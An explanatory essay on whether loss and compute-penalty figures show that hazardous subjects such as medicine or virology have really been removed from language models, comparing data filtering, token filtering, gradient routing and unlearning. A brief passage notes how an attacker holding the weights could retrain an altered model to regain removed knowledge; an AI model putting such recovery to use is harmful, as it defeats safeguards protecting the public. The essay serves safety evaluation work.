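# Loss as a proxy for residual hazardous knowledge in language models

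## What does it mean to remove a subject from a language model, and how is the result measured?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and software repeatedly draws on those probabilities to produce an essay, a program or an answer. The model acquires most of its abilities during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Nobody chooses the subjects one by one, so a collection broad enough to teach chemistry and programming will also contain text about making weapons and breaking into computers, and the model learns from that text too.

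Developers have mostly dealt with hazardous knowledge by training finished models to refuse dangerous requests and by screening what users type and what the model returns. The knowledge stays in the model, though, and a determined user may still get at it. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep a subject out of the model, or to gather it in a part of the network that they can delete. To check whether this worked, they commonly measure how badly the resulting model predicts text about the subject. For small research models, this is often the only practical test.

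### Cross-entropy loss

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of a word. To score a model on a passage, researchers look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, reverse the sign and average over the passage:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens), summed over the T tokens of the passage.

This average is the cross-entropy loss, or loss for short. A token the model gave probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one it gave probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. A passage of just those two tokens has a loss of 2.65. Some papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. For this passage, it is about 14, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, which is impossible on real text because writers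 are not that predictable.

Pretraining lowers the loss through repeated small adjustments to the network. In the forward pass, the network makes predictions on a batch of text. In the backward pass, the training program calculates, for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the network), how steeply the loss on that batch would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. These slopes make up the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the program moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. Filtering changes which text the model trains on, gradient routing changes which parameters each piece of text updates, and unlearning keeps the original training but adds more afterwards with a different aim.

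### A strict standard, and what it leaves out

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should mean only producing a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the training data D without F, the part to be forgotten. Because training involves chance, the definition compares two probability distributions over models. The exact version requires the distributions to be identical, while the approximate version requires some chosen distance between them to stay below a tolerance. The altered model should therefore behave like the reference model trained without F, including on questions about F that the reference can still partly answer.

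It also assumes that there is a list of what F contains. Such a list may exist for one person's records, but nobody has a list of every passage that helps a model learn virology, and a developer worried about virology wants the subject gone, whatever files it came from. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that retraining without certain documents removes those documents' influence but cannot target patterns that the model learned from the rest of the data. A model retrained without any page containing a particular phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned how phone numbers look in general. The paper therefore separates removing training data from suppressing outputs, and argues that neither guarantees the other.

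A model can therefore fully meet the strict definition and still perform well on the subject if the retained text was enough to learn it from. From here on, the *removed domain* is the subject a developer wants to remove from the model, the *retained domain* is everything else, and the *baseline model* is one trained the same way on all the data.

### Filtering documents and tokens

Data filtering is the most direct method. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier, a smaller model that scored each document for harmfulness, and dropped the documents above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the dropped text and one without, and added documents from a larger pool to the filtered set so that both models learned from the same number of examples. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025),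 in *Deep Ignorance*, first ran a check that needed less computing than the classifier. Documents with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, about 92% of the total, were kept without further checks, and only the rest went to the classifier. The whole pipeline took less than 1% of the computing used for training. They also tried discarding every document the blocklist caught.

The threshold is difficult to choose because a low one removes a good deal of ordinary biology, while a high one lets through more missed examples. Missed examples are texts on the removed domain that the classifier failed to flag, so the model trained on them.

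Filtering whole documents is also imprecise, because an otherwise harmless page can contain one relevant paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from scattered phrases in otherwise English documents. They instead filtered single tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried two versions. With loss masking, the model still processes the flagged tokens as context for later words, but training ignores its errors in predicting them. The second version also replaces each flagged token with a neutral marker, so the model never processes the original. Loss masking alone keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still form useful internal representations of medical words by processing them. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in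 the text.

### Gradient routing, step by step

Gradient routing lets a model train on the domain to be removed but controls which parts of the network learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. It applies masks during the backward pass, with different masks for different data. In their language-model experiments, they added extra neurons to some layers, steered learning from selected tokens towards those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. They then repaired the damage with a short round of training on retained text. Their stated aim was a model that lacks the internal machinery for a task, not just one that performs badly at it.

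Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed selective gradient masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In their main experiment, they used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Before training, they set aside a small part of every layer for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. They sorted the articles into three groups, each handled differently during training.

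- On articles labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction. The program computes gradients for all parameters and then sets them to zero everywhere outside the biology part, so only that part learns.
- On a tenth of the remaining articles, labelled as not biology, the program switches the biology part off during the forward pass. The rest of the network has to learn to predict this text without it.
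- The other nine tenths count as unlabelled, and the model trains on them in the ordinary way, with every parameter free to change.

When training ends, the researchers set the biology parameters to zero.

Anyone who can label the biology articles could simply delete them instead. Cloud and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to an effect they call absorption. Once labelled examples have made the designated parameters good at a subject, an unlabelled article on the same subject tends to cause much of its change in those parameters too, so deleting them later also removes that learning. If absorption is reliable, gradient routing can still work when the labels miss enough examples to make filtering fail.

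Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) are small extra feed-forward blocks, one per subject, placed beside the main block in every layer. A layer's output is the sum

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where h is the layer's input, E₁ is the main block, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 or 0 according to whether that module is on. In a model of 800 million parameters they gave modules to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and each module was a tenth as wide as the main block. On a batch of virology text, the main block and the virology module predict together, and the virology module always learns. On general text the main block always learns, and in a fifth of batches a randomly chosen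 module joins in, so that the shared network works acceptably whichever modules are later present. Four switches give sixteen configurations from one training run.

A detail of this design matters for anything one later concludes from it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a short summary of the work for general readers, describes the general-purpose weights as temporarily frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the 800-million-parameter experiments Roland and colleagues froze them only about half the time. On the other batches the shared parameters learned from virology along with the module. This was deliberate, since some exposure improves the shared network, but it means that deleting the module does not delete everything the model learned from virology text. (Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.)

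### Unlearning after the fact

Unlearning removes a subject from a model that has already learned it, which avoids a new pretraining run. The simplest technique surveyed in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on examples of the removed domain. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, now usually called RMU, that changes the network's internal activity instead. RMU pushes that activity away from its original state when the model processes hazardous text and keeps it near that state on harmless text. A third technique, MaxEnt, which Roland and colleagues used for comparison, trains the model to spread its probabilities as evenly as possible over all tokens whenever the removed subject comes up.

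Yoon and colleagues would classify all of these as suppression or obfuscation and reserve the word "unlearning" for the strict standard. This distinction affects how loss should be interpreted. Roland and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all of them has a loss of ln 50,304, about 10.8 nats, on any text, whatever its weights still contain. A model never trained on virology would have a much lower loss on a virology paper, because its knowledge of grammar and general science would help it predict the text. So a higher loss does not always mean more thorough removal. A loss above that of a well-filtered model is evidence that something other than ignorance is raising it.

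### Which loss, on which text

The meaning of "training loss on removed material" depends on the removal method. Filtered text has no training loss, because the model never trained on it. Gradient routing does produce a training loss, but it is measured with the designated part of the network still attached, so it doesn't describe the model left after removal. Under gradient ascent, the training loss on the removed domain is high because the procedure works by raising it.

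Researchers report held-out loss, which is the finished, altered model's loss on text about the removed domain that no model in the comparison was trained on. Shilov and colleagues reserved 5,000 Wikipedia articles in each subject category for this test. Rathi and Radford trained on filtered web pages but tested on medical articles from PubMed. They used a language model to remove documents that were not really medical, then removed unrelated tokens in a further pass. Reserved articles share the training text's style and were labeled by the same classifier, so if the classifier misses some kinds of biology article, the test will omit them too. A separate source avoids some of this overlap, though research articles are only one of the forms in which medical knowledge appears.

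A high loss on the removed subject means little by itself, because a model ruined by training would have a high loss on everything. Studies therefore also report loss on retained text and compare both losses with the baseline model's. Rathi and Radford, for example, used biology preprints as the retained text closest to medicine. Many studies then convert the difference from the baseline into compute, such as how many times less compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss.

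### Knowledge, ability and danger

Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Readers usually want to use it to infer something else, which could be any of at least three things. Suppose a developer removes the subject of beekeeping from a model.

Removing a subject can mean removing knowledge from the model's weights, so that they no longer encode, for example, that a colony building queen cells along the lower edge of its comb is probably about to swarm. Loss comes closest to measuring this, since a model that encodes the fact should predict sentences stating it more accurately.

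Another is ability, which Roland and colleagues define informally as being able to perform a particular type of task. One such task is diagnosing a troubled hive from its owner's description. A model can have this ability without having the knowledge in its weights, because a user can paste a beekeeping manual into the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use information supplied this way. Barez and colleagues add that a model may rebuild a missing ability by combining harmless knowledge it retains. It is also possible for a model to have the knowledge but lack the ability. Li and colleagues make this point about their own benchmark, WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological, chemical and computer weapons. They write that a low score suggests the model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high-scoring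 model may still be unable to reason from separate facts to a working sequence of steps.

Real-world danger depends on people and circumstances that no measurement of a model includes, such as who is asking, what equipment they have, and what they could have found without the model. Bogen and colleagues distinguish the gap between a model and its outputs from the gap between those outputs and how people use them.

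The GRAM paper defines a capability in terms of tasks, but formally states the removal problem in terms of loss, which should be low on the retained domains and high on the removed ones. It lists this reliance on loss among its limitations, and Shilov and colleagues do the same in their paper.

The researchers had a practical reason to measure loss. Studying pretraining requires training many models from scratch, which most research groups can do only with small models, and small models fail tests of dangerous skill whether or not the subject has been removed. Shilov and colleagues judged their models too small for meaningful results on WMDP. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters but gave question-answering tests only to the largest, because smaller baseline models were too weak to show whether filtering had an effect. Chen and colleagues describe the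 models in their headline comparison as medium-sized, but even the unfiltered one scored only 33.7% on WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%, so filtering could lower the score by less than nine percentage points before it reached chance. Loss can still show differences between weak models because every token in the test text yields a graded score, and a model with no chance of passing an exam still improves measurably at predicting medical prose. The drawback is that an experiment on models too weak for a task cannot show whether the ability to do the task falls as the loss rises.

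That link has to be inferred, and the literature relies on two inferences. The first is that the ability is absent when loss on the removed domain is high, which a developer needs to be sound before treating an altered model as safe. The second, less conspicuous but just as common, is that the ability is present when loss is low. Researchers rely on it, for instance, when they retrain an altered model on the removed subject and treat the return of its loss to the baseline's level as the return of the ability. Either inference could hold while the other fails. If every capable model predicts the subject's text well, high loss does rule out the ability, but some models might still predict the text fluently without being able to do anything with it.

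## How is a loss turned into a compute penalty, and what does a 7,000-fold penalty mean?

Both inferences start from a gap between two losses, and a gap in nats is hard to interpret. If an altered model's loss on beekeeping text is 0.3 nats above the baseline's, the model may have lost most of its knowledge of beekeeping or very little of it. Loss falls quickly at the start of pretraining and ever more slowly afterwards. An improvement of 0.3 nats that takes a few hundred steps early on can later require many times the compute used up to that point. Roland and colleagues don't compare raw losses because equal gaps in loss correspond to different amounts of compute, depending on how hard the text is to predict and how large the model is.

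Researchers therefore convert the gap into compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A compute penalty of 10 means a baseline trained with a tenth of the compute would predict text about the removed subject as well as the altered model does.

### Deriving the penalty

When researchers train a series of models of increasing size, each on a correspondingly larger amount of text, the loss usually follows a smooth curve close to a power law:

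L(C) = E + A × C^(−α).

C is compute. E, the floor, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. The other term, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss, which further training can lower. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Ten times as much compute lowers the reducible loss by 11% if α is 0.05 and by 21% if α is 0.10.

Suppose the baseline and the altered model both train with compute C, and the altered model ends with a higher loss, L′, on the removed domain. Call C′ the smaller amount of compute at which a baseline would have had that loss. Then

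L(C) − E = A × C^(−α), and L′ − E = A × C′^(−α).

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels A and leaves (C/C′)^α on the right. Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives

compute penalty = C/C′ = [(L′ − E) / (L(C) − E)]^(1/α).

The penalty is thus the ratio of the two reducible losses, raised to the power 1/α. Because α is small, this exponent is large, at 20 when α is 0.05 and 10 when α is 0.10.

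| Altered model's reducible loss, as a multiple of the baseline's | Penalty if α = 0.05 | Penalty if α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 1.25 | 87 | 9 |
| 1.56 | 7,300 | 85 |
| 2.00 | 1,050,000 | 1,024 |

A model with 56% more reducible loss than the baseline has a penalty of about 7,300 if the exponent α is 0.05, but only about 85 if α is 0.1. Even a change from 0.05 to 0.045 would raise the penalty to about 19,600, and a change to 0.055 would lower it to about 3,200. Errors in the measured losses matter too. At α = 0.05, a 1% error in the ratio of reducible losses changes the penalty by about a fifth. Exponents vary with the text, the model's design and the fitting method, so penalties from two studies are hard to compare unless both report the exponents they used.

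The floor is harder to estimate because no one has trained a model with unlimited compute. If a baseline has a loss of 2.50 and an altered model has a loss of 3.06, a floor of 1.50 leaves reducible losses of 1.00 and 1.56, and α = 0.05 gives a penalty of 7,300. With the same exponent, a floor of zero would lower the ratio of reducible losses to 1.22 and the penalty to 57, while a floor of 1.80 would raise the penalty to about 127,000.

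That comparison exaggerates the problem, because researchers fit the floor and the exponent together to the same measurements. A lower floor leaves more loss to reduce, so matching the observed rate of improvement takes a smaller exponent. If the curve must keep the same steepness at the baseline's final loss, a floor of zero requires α = 0.02 and gives a penalty of about 24,500, while a floor of 1.80 requires α = 0.071 and gives about 3,700. Refitting narrows the range considerably, and the lower floor now gives the larger penalty. Checking how sensitive a published penalty is to the floor therefore requires refitting the whole curve, because changing the floor alone gets the direction of the effect wrong.

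The floor and the exponent matter little if researchers have trained a baseline whose loss on the subject is as high as the altered model's, because they can then read the matching compute off the measured points. The formula becomes important when the altered model's loss is higher than the weakest baseline's, because researchers then have to extend the curve into a region where nobody has trained a model.

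### The medical experiments

The 7,000-fold figure comes from Rathi and Radford's work on token filtering, published in January 2026. They defined the removed domain, medicine, mainly by the topics in medical exams. The definition included clinical information, human physiology, immunology and virology, but not public health, psychiatry, childcare or non-medical biochemistry.

To find medical tokens, they started with a published sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the internal activity of a larger language model into thousands of features, many of them interpretable. They selected 600 features that responded to medical content and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. Labelling a whole training collection this way would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and used it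 to train a less compute-intensive classifier, a 224-million-parameter model that uses the text on both sides of each token.

They then trained four series of models, with sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One series was an unfiltered baseline, one used document filtering, and the other two used token filtering, either by loss masking or by removal. For the largest models, token removal produced a compute penalty of about 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

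The token labels suggest why document filtering did so much less. Medical language was spread thinly over most of the collection, with about 77% of the training documents containing at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the text in them was labeled medical. Document filtering therefore removed a lot of ordinary prose and left medical phrases in thousands of documents it didn't flag.

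Still, penalties of 7,000-fold and 30-fold look further apart than the underlying losses are. If the exponent were 0.05, a 30-fold penalty would correspond to a reducible loss 19% above the baseline's, and a 7,000-fold penalty to one 56% above it. The difference is substantial, but a reader who saw only the penalties might think that one method had worked and the other had barely done anything. Similarly, in models of up to 521 million parameters, they found that starting the filtering 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning. At the same exponent, a factor of ten corresponds to a 12% change in reducible loss.

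### Is the 7,000 measured or extrapolated?

The series has no model small enough to be the baseline for a 7,000-fold penalty on its largest model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. In a compute-optimal series, which gets the lowest loss for each amount of compute, tokens grow in proportion to parameters, at around 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. The largest model here has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it took roughly 900 times as much compute to train. A baseline with a 7,000th of the largest model's compute would have something like 22 million parameters and 430 million tokens of training text.

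Appendix B.1 of the paper describes the calculation as interpolation. Rathi and Radford plot the baseline models' loss against compute on logarithmic scales, connect the points with straight lines, and find the compute at which the line reaches the filtered model's loss. But interpolation between models whose compute differs 900-fold cannot produce a ratio of 7,000. If the baseline curve begins at 61 million parameters, the remaining factor of about eight must come from extending the line beyond the smallest model.

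The 7,000-fold figure could be fully measured if the baselines included a smaller model. The paper's list of model configurations includes a two-layer model of 13 million parameters, a size that Rathi and Radford used for a deliberately weak classifier. A baseline of that size would extend the compute range to about 19,500-fold, which would include the matching point. The appendix does not specify which baselines anchor the lower end of the curve. On the stated range of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the measurements support a penalty of more than 900-fold, and 7,000-fold is an extrapolation.

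The extension probably overstates the penalty. A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law with no floor. If the true floor is above zero, the real curve gets steeper towards the small models, and a baseline would reach the filtered model's poor loss at a somewhat larger size than the line suggests. The correction might be modest over a factor of eight, and it wouldn't bring the penalty anywhere near document filtering's 30, which corresponds to a baseline of about 330 million parameters, well inside the series.

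### Why the penalty grows with scale

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and their appendix gives the mathematical form of the trend. On medical text, the filtered models' loss falls with a smaller exponent, β, than the baseline's, α. If we ignore the loss floor, as they do, and set the two losses equal, the penalty grows in proportion to C^(1 − β/α), where C is compute. If β were half of α, the penalty would grow with the square root of compute, and a 900-fold increase in compute would raise it 30-fold. The 7,000-fold penalty is therefore specific to a model of 1.8 billion parameters, and the same classifier applied to the same text gives a smaller penalty for a smaller model.

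Larger filtered models predict medical text better than smaller ones, but they have a higher compute penalty because their loss falls more slowly with scale than the baseline's. If filtered models stopped improving on medical text altogether, the penalty would rise in proportion to compute, even though their ability to predict that text would stay the same. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, its absolute loss on medical text matters at least as much as its distance from a baseline that the developer does not intend to release.

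It is also uncertain whether the trend holds for much larger models. Rathi and Radford say it could reverse if sufficiently capable models can learn a subject from the few samples that filtering misses, and they call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### GRAM's compute ratio

The group that developed GRAM, the method with a deletable module for each subject, also converts loss into compute, but it uses a different curve. Roland and colleagues train one baseline of the same size as the altered model and measure its loss on each subject about 100 times during the run. They fit a curve to these measurements,

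L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps so far and s₀ is an offset that helps the curve fit the early part of the run. Solving for s gives the step at which the baseline had any given loss ℓ:

L⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.

The compute ratio of an altered model M on a subject is then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of M) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline).

At a fixed model size, every training step uses the same amount of compute, so a given fraction of the steps is the same fraction of the compute. In a post accompanying the paper, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues explain that a score of 1.0 matches the baseline, and 0.5 means the model does as well as the baseline did after half its training. Low scores on the removed domain count as success.

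The researchers used a curve with no lower limit on loss so that they could also place models that beat the baseline, which get a ratio above 1. They also estimated the baseline's steps from its final loss using the fitted curve, instead of using the known number, so that a systematic error in the fit would affect both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. The error cancels completely only if it is proportionally the same at both losses.

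Inverting a compute ratio, so that 0.61 becomes 1.6, does not give a compute penalty comparable with Rathi and Radford's. Their curve connects separate models, each with a size suited to its compute, while GRAM's curve tracks one large model through a single training run. A large model stopped early has usually used more compute to reach a mediocre loss than a smaller model trained to completion would need. Measured against the compute-optimal series, the same altered model would therefore have a larger penalty than its inverted compute ratio, and the gap would widen as the altered model's loss rose.

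The subjects also made up different shares of the training data. In the GRAM experiments on real text, each specialist subject was about 0.25% of the data, and a baseline trained on so little text about a subject is only slightly better at it than a model trained on none. In the medical experiments, the classifier labeled nearly a fifth of documents as medical.

### Results on stories and on specialist text

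The first GRAM experiment used two million synthetic children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which the researchers made removable. In their worked example, they switched on the module for stories about aliens and left the other three off. On stories about deadlines, one of the removed topics, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.61 and a model trained on filtered data had 0.65. These are among the lower values; the averages over all removed topics and configurations were 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for filtering, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 on retained topics.

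Ratios this high correspond to small differences in loss. If the fitted exponent were 0.1 and the offset negligible, a ratio of 0.61 would mean a loss only about 5% above the baseline's. The filtered model's score is a more sensible target on removed subjects than zero, which the paper describes as the ideal. Zero is the score of a model with no training. A model trained on well over a million stories about other topics has learned how sentences work, how characters talk and how a plot resolves, which lowers its loss on a story about deadlines.

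Going below it may even be a bad sign. When Roland and colleagues stopped the shared parameters from learning anything from removable topics, the ratio fell to 0.69 on removed topics but also to 0.90 on general stories. DEMix, an earlier design with a separate module for each domain and no large shared one, had by far the lowest score on removed topics, 0.26, but it also scored 0.25 on general stories, so it had learned very little about anything.

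For the scaling experiment, the researchers moved to web pages, code and scientific papers and trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The amount of text grew in proportion, which makes the largest run about 10,000 times as expensive as the smallest. They included general scientific papers in the retained text, processed in the same way as the specialist ones, so that a model would not lose points merely for being unfamiliar with the layout of a paper. In the configuration they report, virology stays on, while cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp are off. (The accompanying post names virology as the removed subject, which does not match the paper.)

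As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell, while general text and virology stayed close to the baseline. GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering at every size. The trend is in the same direction as Rathi and Radford's result, and this agreement gives it some support because the two groups used different subjects, test text and curves. However, each of the two largest sizes had only one run, so the chance variation at the upper end of the trend is unknown.

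A check in the paper's appendix shows how easily the ratio changes for reasons unrelated to removal. At 200 million parameters, the researchers compared two baselines trained on all the data. In one, each update mixed several kinds of text, and in the other, each update used a single kind. Measured against the mixed baseline, the single-kind baseline had a ratio of 0.95 on general text and 0.76 on the specialist subjects. GRAM with its modules off scored about 0.70 on removed subjects in the same comparison. Changing how the text was grouped therefore lowered the ratio on specialist subjects almost as much as deliberate removal did.

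This matters for the scaling trend because the altered models switched from the single-kind procedure to the mixed one at 5 billion parameters, while the baseline used the mixed one throughout. The switch explains an odd jump in GRAM's score on retained virology at that size. It probably doesn't explain the decline on removed subjects. In the 200-million-parameter test, GRAM's score on those subjects was nearly the same under both procedures (0.70 and 0.69), though each was run only once.

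### The proposed explanation for the widening gap

Roland and colleagues suggest that small models spend most of their training learning things that apply to any text, such as grammar and common words. A model trained without cybersecurity papers can learn these from other text, so it performs only slightly worse than the baseline. Larger models have already learned the general patterns and get more of their further improvement from facts and terms specific to each subject, and the filtered model has no source for the cybersecurity ones.

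They present this as speculation and did not test it separately, but it is consistent with the amounts of text used. Because each subject stayed at a quarter of a percent of the total, the smallest baseline trained on only about 2.4 million tokens of Lisp and the largest on roughly 250 million. A model can't easily fall far behind a baseline that has barely begun to learn the subject. But the design cannot separate the effect of a larger model from that of a hundred times more specialist text, and a frontier developer's training data might contain a very different share of such text. An experiment that enlarged the model while holding the amount of specialist text constant would help to separate the two effects.

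### Compute, cost and skill

Rathi and Radford call the penalty a "compute slowdown". A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model is as poor at medicine as a much smaller baseline trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The term can be misread as the extra compute that training on filtered text would need to match the full baseline. That figure equals the penalty only if the two loss curves have the same exponent. If the filtered exponent were half the baseline's, catching up would take 7,000 squared, or 49 million, times the compute.

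An attacker with a copy of the model's weights would instead train it further on medical text, starting from a network that already handles language well. The compute this takes depends on how quickly that network learns, and the compute penalty would predict it badly, as Rathi and Radford's comparison with RMU shows. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the removed subject. After RMU, a model's loss on medical text was 10.73, three times that of the token-removal model and close to what uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give. An ordinary baseline has a loss that high only at the very start of training, so the compute penalty would be enormous. Yet at 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens of further training as the token-removal model to regain the baseline's loss.

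The penalty has no fixed relation to the probability of harm either. It is based on the average loss over a whole subject, so each token of an article on hip replacements counts as much as a token from the small part of medicine that might worry a developer. A tenfold increase in the penalty could come entirely from higher loss on text that nobody would misuse.

The penalty also doesn't measure how many skills are missing. The filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters has the same average loss on medical articles as a hypothetical model with 22 million, but the two would make different mistakes. The larger model has learned far more about English, arithmetic and the structure of an argument, and mainly lacks medical knowledge. The smaller one was trained on some medical text but is poor at everything.

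The children's story experiments are at the other end of the scale, with an average compute ratio of 0.77 on removed topics. Roland and colleagues gave several models the opening of a story in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The baseline continued with a spaceship landing and a green alien stepping out. GRAM, with its alien module deleted, wrote about tiny robots working in the fields, and the model that had never trained on alien stories also produced a robot. GRAM's continuation had no aliens even though a ratio of 0.77 might suggest that most of the subject had survived. This was one prompt with randomly sampled continuations, so it proves little about how often aliens would appear.

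## How well does loss track what a filtered model can do?

Most evidence about how a model's loss on a subject relates to its ability in that subject comes from unfiltered models. Researchers have often compared these models' loss with their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The two match closely enough to explain why people trust loss as a measure, though the match is closer for some purposes than for others. Direct tests of filtered models are much rarer.

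### The case for loss

A language model answers a question by predicting text, so there is a direct link between its loss on the correct answer and its chance of giving that answer. If the answer is ℓ tokens long and the average loss on those tokens is L, the model produces exactly that answer with probability

P(exact answer) = e^(−ℓL).

If a model's loss on a ten-token answer is 0.5 nats per token, it gives the full answer a probability of 0.7%. At a loss of 0.25 the probability is 8%, and at 0.1 it is 37%. A steady fall in loss can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability.

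Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that researchers normally report a different loss, the average over all the tokens in a large body of text. To test whether that average also tracks ability, they trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved snapshots along the way, and tested the snapshots on twelve benchmarks. Snapshots with the same loss got about the same scores, even when one came from a small model trained for a long time and the other from a large model stopped early.

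The researchers measured how closely scores tracked loss using Spearman's correlation, which is −1 when every fall in loss goes with a rise in score. It was −0.996 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and −0.804 on MMLU, which has exam questions from dozens of subjects. The MMLU correlation is weaker because scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Another exam benchmark and two sets of mathematics problems had thresholds at nearly the same loss. On the two exam benchmarks, the threshold remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability the model gave to the correct option. These thresholds are probably the best support for inferring a missing ability from a high loss, since models with a loss above them had no measurable ability at the tasks.

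Loss also takes little compute to measure, needing one pass over some held-out text and no grading of answers, and it improves from the start of training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, trained twelve models with up to 3 billion parameters and found that, on most benchmarks, only three did better than chance. Three points are too few to fit a reliable curve from compute to score, so they used all twelve models to predict the loss of a larger one, then predicted its score from that loss. For the second step, they fitted a straight line from loss to score using training snapshots that scored at least five points above chance. The line accounted for 93% of the variation in scores on average. The predicted scores were within 5% of the true scores for a model with 7 billion parameters and within 10% for one with 13 billion.

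Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, got an even closer match for an average over 17 tasks. They trained 104 models on three collections of text and fitted the curve

average error = ε − k × e^(−γL),

where L is the loss on general web text, ε is the error rate that models with very high loss approach, and k and γ set how quickly errors fall as loss improves. Using experiments that took a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within 0.05% to 2.94% of its true value, depending on the training text.

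### Medical exams and free answers

Rathi and Radford directly checked what filtered models can do by testing their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, on medical questions. They didn't rely on loss alone because a model trained with loss masking isn't trained to predict medical tokens, so its loss on medical text could be high even if it had learned something about medicine. For this reason, they call loss somewhat "privileged" by loss masking.

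The researchers first trained the models on about 122,000 general multiple-choice questions, which raised accuracy on unseen questions of the same kind from 23% to 66%. They then tested the models on MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, from the US medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored around chance on both. They matched the baseline on other sciences and on non-scientific subjects, apart from a slight dip in biology under token filtering. Since the models could handle multiple-choice questions, the format does not explain the medical scores. The pattern was similar when the researchers skipped the extra training and took the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice.

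To test the models on free-response questions, the researchers trained them to chat and asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. According to the paper's main text, token filtering made answers 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent than the baseline's. A figure caption gives up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for relevance and coherence. The drop is large by either set of figures, but the same models did nearly as well as the baseline on non-medical instructions.

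Some of the filtered models' wrong answers clearly show the gap in their knowledge. When the researchers asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the models answered that a cold involves low temperatures. They had evidently learned that "cold" refers to temperature but not that it is also the name of an illness.

The methods also rank as their losses would suggest. Document filtering raised medical loss much less than token filtering did, and it did less damage to free-response answers and MedQA-USMLE scores. On MedMCQA, both methods left the models near chance.

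This is good evidence that a very high loss goes with very poor performance, but the exams were an easy case. Even the document-filtered model predicted medical text no better than a baseline of about 330 million parameters, which is too small for these tests to be informative, so loss alone would have predicted scores near chance for every filtered model. A harder case would be a filter that raises the loss only moderately, on a model large enough that the baseline does well. Between chance scores at high loss and good scores at low loss, performance could change with loss in many different ways.

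### Averages are easier to predict than single abilities

For those intermediate cases, the main evidence again comes from ordinary models, where loss predicts performance on single tasks much less accurately than it predicts averages. The curve that Gadre and colleagues used to predict a 17-task average so closely was off by 26% to 82% of the true error rate on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. If a model got 30% of the questions wrong, a miss of 80% could mean a prediction of 54%. On three other tasks, the misses ranged from 2% to 29%. These errors are more relevant than the error on the average because a developer who removes a subject usually worries about a few specific abilities within it.

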